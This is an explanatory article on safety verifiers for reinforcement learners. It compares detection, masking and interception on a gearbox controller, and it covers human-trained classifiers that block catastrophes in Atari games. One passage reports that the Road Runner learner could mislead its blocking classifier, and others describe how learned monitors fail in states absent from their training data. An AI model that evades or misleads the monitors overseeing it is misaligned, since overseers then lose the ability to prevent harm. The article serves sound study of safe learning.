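# Detecting or overriding a learning controller's unsafe actions

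## Learning by trial and error under a safety check

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control a system by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results. Researchers have applied it to drones, cars, power grids and robot arms, usually where the best way to act is too complicated to program by hand. The score does not show which action would have been best, so the program has to try several, and some may break a safety rule.

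A verifier is a component, separate from the learner, that judges whether an action is legal in the current situation. In detection, the verifier reports an illegal action but does not stop it. In interception, the verifier checks each chosen action before it runs and can stop it, usually by replacing it with a legal one so that learning can continue. Interception can prevent harm, but it ties the verifier more closely to the learner. How closely depends on how the learner selects actions and updates itself.

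### States, actions and rewards

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) gives the standard account of the learning loop. At each time step the learner receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, and a new state. Everything outside the learner is called the environment. Control engineers call the learner a controller and the environment a plant.

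One of Sutton and Barto's examples is an office robot that collects empty drink cans. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low, and its actions are to search for cans, to wait for someone to bring one, or to go back and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue the robot, the reward is −3. A policy is a rule that assigns each state an action, or a probability for each action. The aim of learning is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time.

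The mathematical form of such a problem is a Markov decision process. It has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. The learner tries to maximise the expected return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

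r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 39% of its face value.

A state is "Markov" if the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that still matters. It must also contain what the safety rules depend on. For example, a rule that forbids two opposite commands in quick succession can't be checked from a state that omits the previous command. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that designers therefore often add safety-relevant quantities to the state.

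### Q-learning

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, works with a table of estimates. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every step the learner corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × ( r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

Here s is the state the learner was in, a the action it took, r the reward it received and s′ the state it reached. The maximum is the highest estimate among all actions a′ available in s′. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is a new estimate of the action's value. The expression in parentheses is the difference between the new estimate and the old one, and the learning rate α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of that difference the update adds to the old estimate.

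*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) uses an example to show how the estimates spread. The environment is a corridor of three cells with an exit at each end, and only the exit beyond the third cell pays a reward, of 1. All entries start at zero, with γ = 0.9 and α = 1. In the first run, the learner reaches the rewarding exit by chance, and the entry for stepping out of the third cell rises to 1. In the second run, the entry for moving from the second cell to the third rises to 0.9, and in the third run, the entry for moving from the first cell to the second rises to 0.81. The learner does this without a map of the corridor, using only a record of the state, action, reward and next state at each step.

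For large problems, a neural network replaces the table, but the form of the correction stays the same. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces deep Q-networks, actor–critic methods and safe reinforcement learning back to the same family of updates.

Q-learning provably converges to the correct values if it stores them in a table, shrinks its learning rate suitably, and keeps updating every action in every state. Any safety rule conflicts with the last condition, because it forbids some of those actions. A learner that never executes the forbidden actions can find, at most, the best policy that avoids them.

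### Exploration, on-policy and off-policy learning

A learner that always takes the action with the highest current estimate can get stuck on a mediocre one. Exploration means trying other actions to find out whether they are better. In the simplest scheme, ε-greedy selection, the learner has a small probability ε (epsilon) of picking at random from all the actions, and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimate.

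Sutton and Barto measured the effect of exploration on 2,000 randomly generated problems with ten actions each. A learner that never explored earned about 1 point per step, out of a possible 1.55, and found the best action in only about a third of the problems. A learner that chose at random on one step in ten (ε = 0.1) usually found the best action, but its random choices kept it from choosing that action more than 91% of the time.

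Learning methods also differ in which policy they evaluate. An on-policy method estimates the value of the policy that is currently choosing the actions, including its random choices. An off-policy method can learn about one policy from actions that another policy chose. Q-learning is off-policy because its update uses the highest estimated value among the next actions, regardless of which action the learner takes. It can therefore reuse old learning records or records from a different controller. Sarsa, a similar on-policy method, instead uses the estimated value of the action the learner actually takes next.

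Sutton and Barto illustrate the difference with a grid where the shortest route to the goal runs along a cliff. The learner loses 1 point for each step and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. With ε = 0.1, Q-learning learned the correct values for the route along the edge but occasionally fell off because some of its random steps went over the cliff. Sarsa's estimates took the random steps into account, and it settled on a longer route away from the edge. Sarsa scored higher during learning, although its route would score lower than Q-learning's if neither took random steps. A verifier that blocked the step over the edge would let Q-learning keep the short route without the falls.

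Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, without choosing actions from a table of values. The policy is a formula, usually a neural network, that turns a state into action probabilities. The method repeatedly shifts the formula's parameters in the direction that should raise the expected return. In REINFORCE, the classical version, each update grows with the return that followed an action and shrinks with the probability the policy had given to that action. These updates are noisy, so many methods also learn a critic, a function that estimates the expected return from a state or an action, and use it to reduce the noise. The policy is then called the actor. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) lists PPO, which is on-policy, and TD3, which is off-policy, among current actor–critic methods.

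### The verifier as a function

The simplest verifier is a function φ(s, a) that returns 1 if action a is legal in state s and 0 otherwise. A lookup is enough to check some rules, such as a ban on a particular command in a particular state. Rules about consequences, such as never hitting an obstacle, are harder to check because the verifier has to predict where the action leads.

Krasowski and colleagues describe how a verifier can guarantee that an action is safe. It computes a set of states that is sure to include every state the action could lead to, and returns 1 only if every state in the set is safe and has at least one verified action. A system that starts in a state with a verified action, and takes only verified actions, therefore always has another one available.

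Such a verifier never passes an unsafe action, but it may reject a safe one that it could not prove safe. A very cautious verifier can therefore leave the learner little to explore. A hard guarantee of this kind requires a model that covers everything relevant to safety in the real system, though the model can be much simpler than the system itself.

### Where the verifier can sit

In the simplest case, the learner has finished training and always takes the action with the highest value, so a verifier can check every state in the stored policy for illegal actions. *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Van Wesel and Goodloe, 2017), a NASA report built around a learning gearbox controller, also considers doing this while learning continues, by re-checking only the states that an update has changed. The approach requires deterministic action selection, because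 the stored policy no longer determines what the learner will do once it explores at random.

A verifier can check actions as they are executed without access to the policy, and report any that break a rule, including rules about sequences of actions. However, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) warn in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* that a monitor that reacts only when the observed record starts to violate the rule may be too late to guarantee safety. For example, a monitor that checks only for collisions would not react to a car that is already going too fast to avoid one.

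Interception places the verifier between the learner and the environment. The learner proposes an action, the verifier evaluates φ, and if the action is illegal, the verifier replaces it with a legal one. The replacement may be a fixed fallback, a random legal action or the legal action closest to the proposed one, a variant called projection. The verifier must work in real time because most physical systems cannot be paused while it computes.

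In masking, the verifier removes illegal actions before the learner chooses, and the learner selects from the rest at random or by value. The verifier must therefore check every available action at each step, whereas interception requires checking only the action the learner proposes. If the verifier has time to confirm only one or two actions, the learner has almost nothing to compare. In the literature on shields, which are verifiers computed in advance from a formal rule and a model, a mask is called a pre-shield and an interceptor is called a post-shield.

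### Why learning makes verification hard

Conventional verification assumes that the program under test does not change. Van Wesel and Goodloe note that this assumption holds for a learner that stops changing after training, but not for one that keeps learning in use, because each change can invalidate the earlier proof.

A tiny update can switch the learner's preferred action. If two actions in some state have estimated values of 0.500 and 0.499, a correction of 0.002 to either can reverse their order. When the estimates are stored in a table, the change affects only that state, so re-checking it takes little computation. A neural network uses the same weights for many states, so a single update can also shift preferences in states the learner has not visited for a long time.

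Exploration can also lead to unsafe actions, because it selects actions that do not have the highest learned value. Suppose a state has four actions, one of them illegal, and the learner chooses at random with probability ε = 0.1. Even after learning that the illegal action is the worst, it still selects that action on 2.5% of visits, and the chance of doing so at least once in a hundred visits is about 92%. Lowering ε reduces the risk but slows the search for better actions. At the start of training, the learner also has no information about which actions are harmful, and without outside help it finds out by taking them.

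### Two kinds of coupling

Van Wesel and Goodloe wrote that interception allows any method of selecting actions but "greatly increases the coupling" between the learning system and its verification. Coupling here is the extent to which the verifier and the learner depend on each other's internals.

Safety coupling is how much the safety guarantee requires from the learner. A verifier that reads the stored policy has high coupling because it needs the policy, the rule for selecting actions and notice of every update. A mask needs access to the step where the learner selects an action. An interceptor that supplies its own replacement actions has among the loosest coupling available, because it needs only the current state and the proposed action, and its verdicts remain valid however the learner changes.

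Learning coupling is what the learner needs from the verifier to learn well. Suppose the learner proposes action a, but the verifier executes action b instead. The reward and next state then result from b. If the training record lists a, the learner credits a with the results of b. If it lists b, the record is accurate, but the action did not come from the learner's policy. An off-policy method such as Q-learning can still learn from that record, but it is poorly suited to an on-policy method, whose update relies on the current policy having chosen the action. Krasowski and colleagues therefore expect recording the executed action to work better for off-policy learners, and recording the proposed action to work better for on-policy ones. A designer can also subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the verifier steps in. All of these options except recording the proposed action without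 a penalty require the verifier to report back to the learner.

Masking avoids the mismatch between proposed and executed actions, but it also requires a change to the learning update. In Q-learning, the maximum over next actions has to exclude the illegal ones, or the estimates will include value from actions the learner can never take.

When the verifier replaces a proposed action a with b in some state, recording a is still accurate if the verifier is treated as part of the environment. Sutton and Barto count as environment anything the learner cannot change at will, which includes a fixed verifier. In this altered environment, proposing a in that state has the effects of b. But both proposals earn the same reward, so the learner has no reason to prefer proposing b. Its policy may keep proposing illegal actions indefinitely, and it is safe only while the verifier stays in place.

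## Inspecting or intercepting a learning gearbox controller

In their 2017 NASA report, van Wesel and Goodloe spend about a page on the choice between inspecting a learner and intercepting its actions. They argue from what they call a toy example, automatic gearbox software that learns when to shift, and report no trials of it.

### The controller and its rules

The controller's state consists of three numbers: the car's speed rounded down to a whole number, the engine speed in steps of 500 revolutions per minute (RPM), and the current gear, from first to fifth. Its three actions are to shift up, shift down or stay in gear. If the car's speed ranges from 0 to 30 metres per second and the engine speed from 1,000 to 6,000 RPM, there are 31 × 11 × 5 = 1,705 states, and the Q-table has 5,115 entries. Many of these states never occur, because the gear and the car's speed together largely determine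 the engine speed.

The controller's task is to reach 30 metres per second (108 km/h) as fast as possible. It receives a big reward, divided by the time taken, for reaching that speed, and small rewards along the way for its current speed. It receives a big penalty if the car is still below that speed after 40 seconds, and a high penalty for any action that would break the gearbox, such as shifting down at high engine speed. The controller learns through basic Q-learning with ε-greedy selection and starts without a model of the car.

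The last penalty teaches the controller to avoid a damaging shift, but only after it has made one. Van Wesel and Goodloe therefore state their safety requirements separately from the rewards. Six of them concern the controller's actions:

| Requirement | What it forbids | What a verifier has to know |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Shifting down in first gear | The current gear |
| R2 | Shifting up in fifth gear | The current gear |
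| R3 | Causing the engine to exceed 6,000 RPM | The engine speed that the action will lead to |
| R4 | Causing the engine to drop below 1,000 RPM in any gear but first | The engine speed that the action will lead to |
| R5 | Shifting twice in immediate succession | The previous action |
| R6 | Shifting too quickly | The number of steps since the last shift |

### Reading the table or stopping the action

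The first method for R1 and R2 is to inspect the learned table and re-check a state whenever an update changes its values. The action with the highest value must not be a downshift in first gear or an upshift in fifth. This check can reveal an illegal choice in a state before the car reaches it.

If all entries in the starting table are zero, the three actions tie in every state, and the controller's choice depends on how its code breaks ties. A common rule is to take the first action on the list. If that is the downshift, all 341 first-gear states fail the inspection before learning begins. The verifier therefore needs the tie-breaking rule as well as the table.

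The larger difficulty is that inspection requires deterministic action selection. ε-greedy selection sometimes picks an action at random, so it can produce a downshift in first gear whatever the table contains. Van Wesel and Goodloe point out that removing the random choices would make inspection work again but would limit exploration.

Their second method is interception, in which the verifier forces the controller to choose again after an illegal choice. They think it is safer than inspection and restricts exploration as little as possible, but requires much closer coupling.

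### A passive log restricts nothing either

The comparison omits the passive check of executed actions, which appears elsewhere in the same report. On the gearbox, this check would log each action with the current gear and report any downshift in first gear. The controller can explore at random and has more freedom than under interception, because it can also try illegal shifts and learn from the penalties.

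The exploration argument is therefore a valid objection to inspecting a fixed policy, but not to detection in general. Interception prevents the illegal shift, whereas a log records it too late to protect the gearbox.

Exploration does not have to be random, which weakens the argument even against inspection. If every entry in the table starts higher than any return the controller could earn, a controller that always takes the action with the highest value will try each action in turn, because each result lowers the entry for the action it just tried. A verifier could read those choices from the table in advance, but it would still need some way to stop the illegal ones.

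Goodloe also worked on Copilot, a language for writing passive monitors for aircraft and other embedded systems. In *Copilot*, Pike, Wegmann and colleagues (2012) set four limits on such a monitor. It must not change the behaviour of the system it watches unless that system has already broken a rule. It must not make recertification onerous, interfere with the system's timing, or use more space, weight and power than the system can spare. In each cycle the monitor samples some variables, updates its own memory and calls a function if the system has broken a rule. In *Copilot 3*, Perez, Dedden and Goodloe (2020) connected such monitors to NASA's flight software, where the function writes a message to a log.

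An interceptor cannot stay within all of these limits. It changes the controller's behaviour before any violation has occurred, and the gearbox has to wait while it checks each command. A crash is also more serious than with a logger. The gearbox keeps working if a logger crashes, but a crashed interceptor either blocks every command or lets them all through unchecked, depending on the design.

Detection can require close coupling too. Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho (2023), in *Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, designed monitors that report how well a controller has learned its environment. The monitors do not alter the learning, but they have to store past transitions and query the controller's policy. If they cannot read the policy, they have to estimate it from observed actions, with some error. Their calculation also requires the controller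 to have tried every action in every state at least once. An interceptor that enforces R1 on a gearbox would prevent this, so the designer would have to leave the illegal actions out of the calculation.

### Random downshifts in first gear

The earlier calculation for a learner with four actions also applies to the gearbox controller, which has three. Suppose the car is in first gear, the action with the highest value is legal, and ε is 0.1. Each step has a probability of 0.1/3, or about 0.033, of breaking R1. The chance of completing 100 such steps without a violation is (1 − 0.1/3)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.034, so about 97% of 100-step runs in first gear contain at least one illegal downshift. The average run contains 3.3.

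Lowering ε would help only if it were set very low. To reduce the chance of a violation in 100 steps to 1%, ε would have to fall to about 0.0003. The controller would then make about one random choice every 3,300 steps.

With interception, the controller redraws after each veto until it produces a legal action. The probabilities of the two legal actions keep their ratio and now add up to 1. For the best action, that gives 0.933/0.967, or about 0.966, and for the other legal action 0.033/0.967, or about 0.034. The table compares this with a mask:

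| Method | Best action | Other legal action | Downshift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interception | 0.933 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Veto and redraw | 0.966 | 0.034 | 0 |
| Mask | 0.950 | 0.050 | 0 |

These figures support van Wesel and Goodloe's claim that interception hardly restricts exploration, since the controller tries the other legal action about as often as before. Almost all the probability that the veto takes from the downshift goes to the best action. A mask divides the random choices equally between the two legal actions, so the controller explores somewhat more than it does with a redraw.

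The figures depend on the highest-valued action being legal, and interception can itself make that condition fail.

### The value of a shift that never happens

Q-learning corrects an entry only when it has a learning record for that action. Suppose the verifier vetoes every downshift in first gear, and the controller stores only executed actions, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends for training value estimates. The entry for the downshift keeps its initial value, which is often 0. If the two legal actions in some first-gear state have values of −2 and −5, perhaps because the car is unlikely to reach 30 metres per second in time, the downshift, still at 0, has the highest value of the three.

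This affects the controller's choices first. In that state, ε-greedy selection proposes the downshift with probability 0.933. If the controller redraws by the same rule after every veto, it needs 15 draws on average to produce a legal action. The two legal actions are then equally likely, because each can come up only through a random choice, so the controller ignores what it has learned about their values, −2 and −5. If ε were 0, it would propose the downshift forever. A usable redraw therefore has to exclude the vetoed action.

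Excluding the downshift from the choice of action leaves the learning update wrong. Suppose a step earns reward r and brings the car into this state, with a discount factor of 0.9. The best the controller can do from there is −2, so the update's target should be r + 0.9 × (−2), or r − 1.8. The ordinary Q-learning maximum uses the downshift's 0 instead, which gives a target of r, too high by 1.8. The error spreads to earlier states and can reach 1.62 one step further back. More training does not remove the error, because the controller never obtains a record that would correct the 0.

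An entry of 0 does no harm when the legal actions have positive values, such as 5 and 2, because it is never the maximum. The gearbox has both positive rewards and penalties, so the error would appear mainly in states where the penalties dominate.

In *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) studied Q-learning without unsafe exploration on FrozenLake, a small grid with holes in the ice. The learner never entered a hole during training, and the entries for the unsafe actions stayed at zero. Standard Q-learning overestimated the values of states near the holes. This confirms that untried entries stay uncorrected, but it is weaker evidence for the arithmetic above. Standard FrozenLake has no negative rewards, so unless Lim and colleagues changed the rewards, an entry of zero could not have inflated the maximum.

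The direct remedy, which masking also requires, is to leave illegal actions out of the maximum in the update. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) shows why with a small decision tree. One branch leads to a return of 3 through an unsafe state, or 1 if the learner avoids that state. The other leads safely to 2. Ordinary Q-learning values the first branch at 3 and takes it. If a safety check applies only when the learner chooses an action, the learner still takes the first branch, but the check blocks the unsafe state at the next fork and the learner ends up with 1. If the update also skips the unsafe action, the value of the first branch falls to 1, and the learner takes the second branch for 2. In this example, the learner already had the correct value for the unsafe action, so the problem is not limited to entries that start at zero.

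The remedy ties the verifier to the learner's code. Gymnasium's *Action Masking in the Taxi Environment*, a tutorial for a widely used library of learning environments, trains a Q-learner that uses the list of valid actions in three places: the random choice, the choice of the highest-valued action, and the maximum in the update. An interceptor that only checks proposed actions would cover the first two, but the update needs a verdict on every action in the next state. The neural-network version by Kalweit and colleagues repeatedly learns from batches of old records and needs the legal actions for each record. A gearbox learner that replays 32 records at a time would therefore need 96 verdicts per update.

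For R1 and R2, the designer can use a simpler solution: before training, set the table entries for downshifts in first gear and upshifts in fifth gear to minus infinity. The interceptor keeps the controller from executing these shifts, so their entries never change, and neither the greedy choice nor the maximum will select them. The verifier then only has to catch these shifts when the controller chooses them at random. This works because the two rules depend only on the gear, which is part of the table's state.

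Another approach leaves the learner unchanged and treats the interceptor as part of the environment. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learner can train this way without any knowledge of the interceptor. Learning stays safe, and the usual convergence guarantees still hold. A policy that is optimal in the altered environment performs as well as the best safe policy, as long as the same interceptor stays in place. In the gearbox, the interceptor could replace every downshift in first gear with staying in gear, and the controller would record the result under the downshift it proposed. The downshift's value then approaches the value of staying, which is either −2 or −5. In both cases the maximum is −2, and the error of 1.8 disappears.

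The proof requires an interceptor that follows a fixed rule and is perfect, meaning that it passes every safe action and changes only those that would make later safety impossible to guarantee. Van Wesel and Goodloe's redraw does not follow a fixed rule, because the action that follows a veto depends on the controller's current table. Their interceptor is therefore more closely coupled to the learner than an interceptor has to be.

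Recording the proposed action can also go wrong if the designer misjudges what a veto does. *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Seurin, Preux and Pietquin, 2019) examines systems in which a rejected action leaves the learner in the same state with no reward. Q-learning then values the rejected action at γ times the best value in that state. With γ = 0.99 and a best legal value of 10, the rejected action is worth 9.9, which is hard to tell apart from the best action. In the gearbox example, the entry would stay at 0 and the error of 1.8 would remain. In the paper's test maze, where only 3 of 15 actions were valid in each room, a standard deep Q-network kept repeating forbidden actions and reached the exit only about 20% of the time. It did better with an extra training term that pushed the values of rejected actions below those of valid ones.

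### Engine speed requires a prediction

R3 and R4 are rules about an action's consequences. A log records the engine speed after the action, but an interceptor needs a model to predict it.

A very simple model can predict the immediate effect of a shift. Suppose the engine turns 2.0 times for each turn of the output shaft in second gear and 1.4 times in third. A downshift from third to second at constant road speed multiplies the engine speed by 2.0/1.4, or about 1.43. At 4,500 RPM in third gear, the shift would take the engine to about 6,430 RPM and break R3. The highest safe engine speed for this shift is 4,200 RPM.

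The controller's state is too coarse for the 4,200 RPM limit, because one of its steps covers everything from 4,000 to 4,499 RPM. The verifier has to reject the downshift across that whole step or read the sensor directly. Van Wesel and Goodloe also assume that sensor readings are accurate to within 5%, so the verifier would have to reject the downshift at any reading above 3,990 RPM to be sure that the true engine speed is at most 4,200 RPM.

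Staying in gear can also break R3. If the car is accelerating in second gear at 5,950 RPM, the engine may pass 6,000 RPM before the next decision, so the verifier would have to force an upshift. In fifth gear it can't, because R2 forbids an upshift. A downshift would make the engine turn even faster, and the controller can't reduce the throttle. To avoid this situation, the verifier has to predict several steps ahead, or another system has to limit the engine.

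If no model exists, van Wesel and Goodloe suggest learning one while the controller trains. The requirement then becomes probabilistic, for example that the gearbox must have at most a 10⁻⁵ probability of causing the engine to exceed 6,000 RPM. They warn that this relies heavily on the training environment being representative. Their assumptions allow slopes of up to 20%, and a model learned on flat roads could badly mispredict how quickly a car slows down on such a hill.

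A verifier that estimates the risk only by counting outcomes needs about 300,000 trials without a violation to be 95% confident that the probability of one is below the limit of 10⁻⁵. An interceptor that vetoes doubtful shifts prevents the controller from collecting those trials. A model based on gear ratios needs far fewer trials.

### Shift sequences require a memory

Whether a shift breaks R5 or R6 depends on what the controller did before. Van Wesel and Goodloe rewrite both rules as lists of illegal sequences. R5 forbids the four pairs of consecutive shifts: up–up, down–down, up–down and down–up. R6 forbids two shifts separated by fewer than η (eta) steps of staying in gear. This includes shifts with no steps between them, which are the same four pairs R5 forbids, so a verifier that enforces R6 with η of at least 1 does not have to check R5 separately.

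The only memory this requires is a counter, which goes up by one whenever the gearbox stays in gear, up to a maximum of η, and resets to zero after a shift. A new shift is legal only when the counter has reached η. Pike and colleagues give this kind of resettable counter as an example Copilot program. For R5 alone, Copilot's operator for the previous value of a signal is enough.

An interceptor has to count steps since the last executed shift rather than the last proposed one. If the controller proposes an upshift too early and the verifier keeps it in gear, the counter should go up by one. If the counter reset to zero on the proposal, a controller that kept proposing shifts would never be allowed to make one.

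The controller also needs the counter in its state to learn well, because otherwise the same state would sometimes permit a shift and sometimes not. If η is 3, the counter has four possible values, so adding it to the state increases the number of states from 1,705 to 6,820. The proof by Oh and colleagues depends on this addition too, because without the counter in the state the interceptor would not follow a fixed rule.

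The rules can also conflict. Suppose the car has just shifted into second gear and is accelerating so hard that the engine will pass 6,000 RPM within η steps. R3 then forbids staying in second gear, and R6 forbids another shift. No legal action remains, so vetoing and redrawing would never end. Van Wesel and Goodloe do not say which rule should take priority. The designer would have to rank the rules or have the verifier block actions that lead to such a state.

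### What the interceptor must read, call and time

Put together, the requirements show what the coupling consists of for the interceptor that van Wesel and Goodloe describe.

- It must read the proposed action before the gearbox receives it, as well as the current gear, the road speed and the unrounded engine speed. It also needs a record of the executed actions.
- It must be able to call the controller's selection routine for another choice, with the vetoed action excluded. It must control the only route by which commands reach the gearbox. It also has to tell the update routine which action the gearbox executed and which actions are legal in the next state.
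- It must finish the check and any redraws before the next command is due, and it must count control steps in time with the gearbox.

The time limit is another reason to exclude vetoed actions. If there are three actions and at least one is legal, the controller then needs at most two redraws. In the earlier example, where the downshift has the highest value, redrawing without exclusion takes more than 50 draws about 3% of the time. Perez and colleagues require monitors to run in constant time and memory, a requirement that unlimited redrawing does not meet.

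Counting steps correctly requires a shared clock. Pike and colleagues warn that a monitor that samples at the wrong moments can miss a value or read it twice. A gearbox monitor that read one upshift twice, or missed the steps between two shifts, would report a breach of R5 that never happened. If the monitor only kept a log, the result would be a false alarm, but an interceptor would block a legal shift.

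Most of the calls to the controller become unnecessary if the verifier supplies its own replacement action. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) describes an enforcer that treats the controller as a black box. It observes the inputs and corrects the outputs only when necessary. It can also insert an action if the controller fails to produce one in time. In the gearbox, staying in gear would be a suitable replacement for shifts that break R1, R2, R5 or R6, unless the engine is close to one of its limits. The enforcer's guarantee does not depend on how the controller learns, and designers of shields claim the same for theirs. To learn correct values, the controller would still need either a list of legal next actions or records of its own proposals.

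## Penalising or blocking catastrophes in Atari games

Van Wesel and Goodloe could write the gearbox rules in a few lines, but they reported no trials. In the same year, *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested interception in three Atari games without any written rules for the verifier. A person watched the learner play and blocked each action that was about to cause a catastrophe, an outcome unacceptable even at the start of training. A classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, then trained on the person's decisions and took over the blocking. For comparison, other learners were penalised for each catastrophe but not blocked from causing it.

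### From a person to a classifier

The first stage lasted about four and a half hours. Saunders or Sastry watched every frame of a slowed-down game while an untrained learner played. If they blocked a proposed action, the game received a safe action instead, and the learner received a penalty in place of its reward. The software stored each state, the proposed action, and whether the person had blocked it.

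In the second stage, the researchers paused the game and trained a neural network to predict the person's decision from the screen image and the proposed action. The network outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the classifier blocks any action that scores above a threshold. A low threshold misses fewer catastrophes but blocks more safe actions. The researchers aimed to miss none, so they favoured a low threshold and raised it only as far as the learner needed to make progress.

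In the third stage, the classifier took the person's place and the game ran at normal speed for 12 to 24 hours. It checked every action and did not change during this stage.

In Pong the replacement action was always "up", and in Space Invaders it was the learner's own action without the shot. In Road Runner the learner had to choose again, as in van Wesel and Goodloe's proposal. The classifier never blocked the action it rated least dangerous, so the learner always had an action left.

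The researchers chose only catastrophes that a single action could prevent at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong would not qualify, because the decisive mistake often comes hundreds of frames earlier. The person therefore had to recognise immediate danger but did not need to play well.

### Catastrophes with and without blocking

The learners used A3C, an on-policy actor–critic method, and Double DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. Both were standard algorithms at the time. The paper shows most totals only as curves, so "up to" in the table refers to the top of the chart's scale.

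| | Pong | Space Invaders | Road Runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | The paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen | The player shoots their own defensive barriers | The player loses a life on Level 1 |
| Algorithm | A3C | Double DQN | A3C |
| Human labour | 4 to 4.5 hours | 4 to 4.5 hours | 4 to 4.5 hours |
| No oversight | Over 10,000, up to 800,000 | Over 10,000, up to 1 million | Over 10,000, up to 60,000 |
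| Penalty only | Up to 80 | Up to 180,000 | Up to 14,000 |
| Blocking and penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 per 10,000 frames, compared with 1 per 200 without oversight |

At first, a person also blocked catastrophes for the penalty-only learners. After that, these learners received only the penalty, while the other group received the penalty and still had its catastrophic actions replaced. The difference between the last two rows therefore comes from this later blocking.

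In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the best score a learner could get in a whole game, so no score could make up for a catastrophe. Space Invaders was a weaker test of penalties because its Double DQN learner clipped every reward to +1 or −1. The penalty for shooting a barrier was therefore no larger than the reward for hitting one enemy.

The blocked learners improved faster than the penalised ones and reached better scores overall. An earlier draft in Evans's slides, *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, gave a less favourable result for Pong, where the blocked learner finished with a slightly lower score because the classifier also stopped some safe moves.

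### Why a penalised learner repeats a catastrophe

The penalised learners became much safer, but their catastrophe rates did not appear to be falling to zero. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, had already described a likely cause. Updates from ordinary play can gradually erase what a neural network, unlike a table, has learned from a catastrophe.

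The better the learner avoids catastrophes, the fewer records of them it trains on. The Double DQN learner in Space Invaders kept only its latest million records, so after a million steps without a catastrophe it would have had no examples of one left. The A3C learner in Pong updated its policy from only its latest 20 steps. Once a learner forgets the penalty for a catastrophic action, it tries the action again, receives the penalty and relearns to avoid it.

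Keeping every record does not solve the problem, because catastrophes make up a shrinking share of the records. If 100 of 100 million records contain a catastrophe and the learner draws 32 records at random for each update, it will draw one with a catastrophe about once every 31,000 updates.

Saunders and colleagues tested this explanation on the blocked Pong learner by counting how often it still proposed a catastrophic action. They switched off its learning, its random choice of actions, or both:

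| Attempted catastrophes per game | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice by the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

With learning on, removing random choice raised the catastrophe rate, which suggests that random choice was not the main cause. Switching off learning lowered the rate in both rows. The evidence is weaker in the first row, where the difference is only about twice its standard error. Even after the learner had mastered the game, its probability of choosing the catastrophic action fluctuated between one in a billion and 0.3.

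The blocked learner therefore also forgot, but its attempts did no harm. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) point out in the conference version of *Trial without Error* that the classifier cannot forget because its training has ended.

Lipton and colleagues instead trained a second network to predict whether a catastrophe was near, and subtracted its prediction from the target of the Q-learning update. Half of that network's training examples came from a permanent store of dangerous states, which kept it from forgetting them. However, the learner has to cause catastrophes to fill the store, so this method can reduce later catastrophes but can't prevent the first ones.

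### When the verifier is itself learned

The gearbox rule against shifting down in first gear is correct in every state, but a classifier is reliable only in states similar to its training examples, and successful blocking limits which examples it gets. In the Pong draft that Evans presented, the person had always stopped the paddle before it came within a certain distance of the forbidden zone, so the training data had no frames from closer in. When the researchers tested the classifier on such frames, it still blocked every downward move, though with less confidence the closer the paddle was. It also needlessly blocked most upward moves.

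The learner's behaviour also determines which states the verifier has to judge. In Space Invaders, the learner started on the left. After the person blocked its shots at the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier and for many games never moved under the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimated that collecting examples there would have taken 70 hours of labelling, so they instead started some games with the player in the centre or on the right.

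As the learner improves, it reaches states that did not occur while the person was watching, so a high score on examples from early play can overstate how reliable the classifier will be later. The classifier's errors do harm only in states the learner visits, but if an unblocked catastrophe earns a reward, the reward encourages the learner to return to it. In Road Runner, blocking failed in part because the learner could mislead the classifier. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) gives this as a reason to study how learning algorithms respond to being overridden.

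The person's labelling mistakes also affect how well the classifier works. After an early Road Runner classifier performed badly, the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in its 20,000 training frames. The retrained classifier let through one-twentieth as many deaths per frame.

A classifier trained on one learner sometimes works on others. In Pong, a classifier trained on one A3C learner also blocked every catastrophe by A3C learners with other designs, by a Double DQN learner, and by a learner that had earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. The zone's boundary is simple enough for a small set of examples to define it.

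*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a similar gap in the training data for a robot's safety critic, a network that estimates how close an action brings the robot to failure. If the data comes from a policy that only avoids failure, it may include no examples of the robot grasping a bag or dragging it along a table, which are the actions the critic has to evaluate once the robot starts its task.

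False alarms also become more common relative to real catastrophes as the learner improves. If one proposed action in 100,000 is catastrophic, about the rate in Pong after the learner had improved, a classifier that wrongly blocks 1% of safe actions makes about 1,000 needless interventions for every justified one.

### The cost of human labour

Saunders and colleagues estimate the person's time, C, as a product:

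C = t × ρ × N

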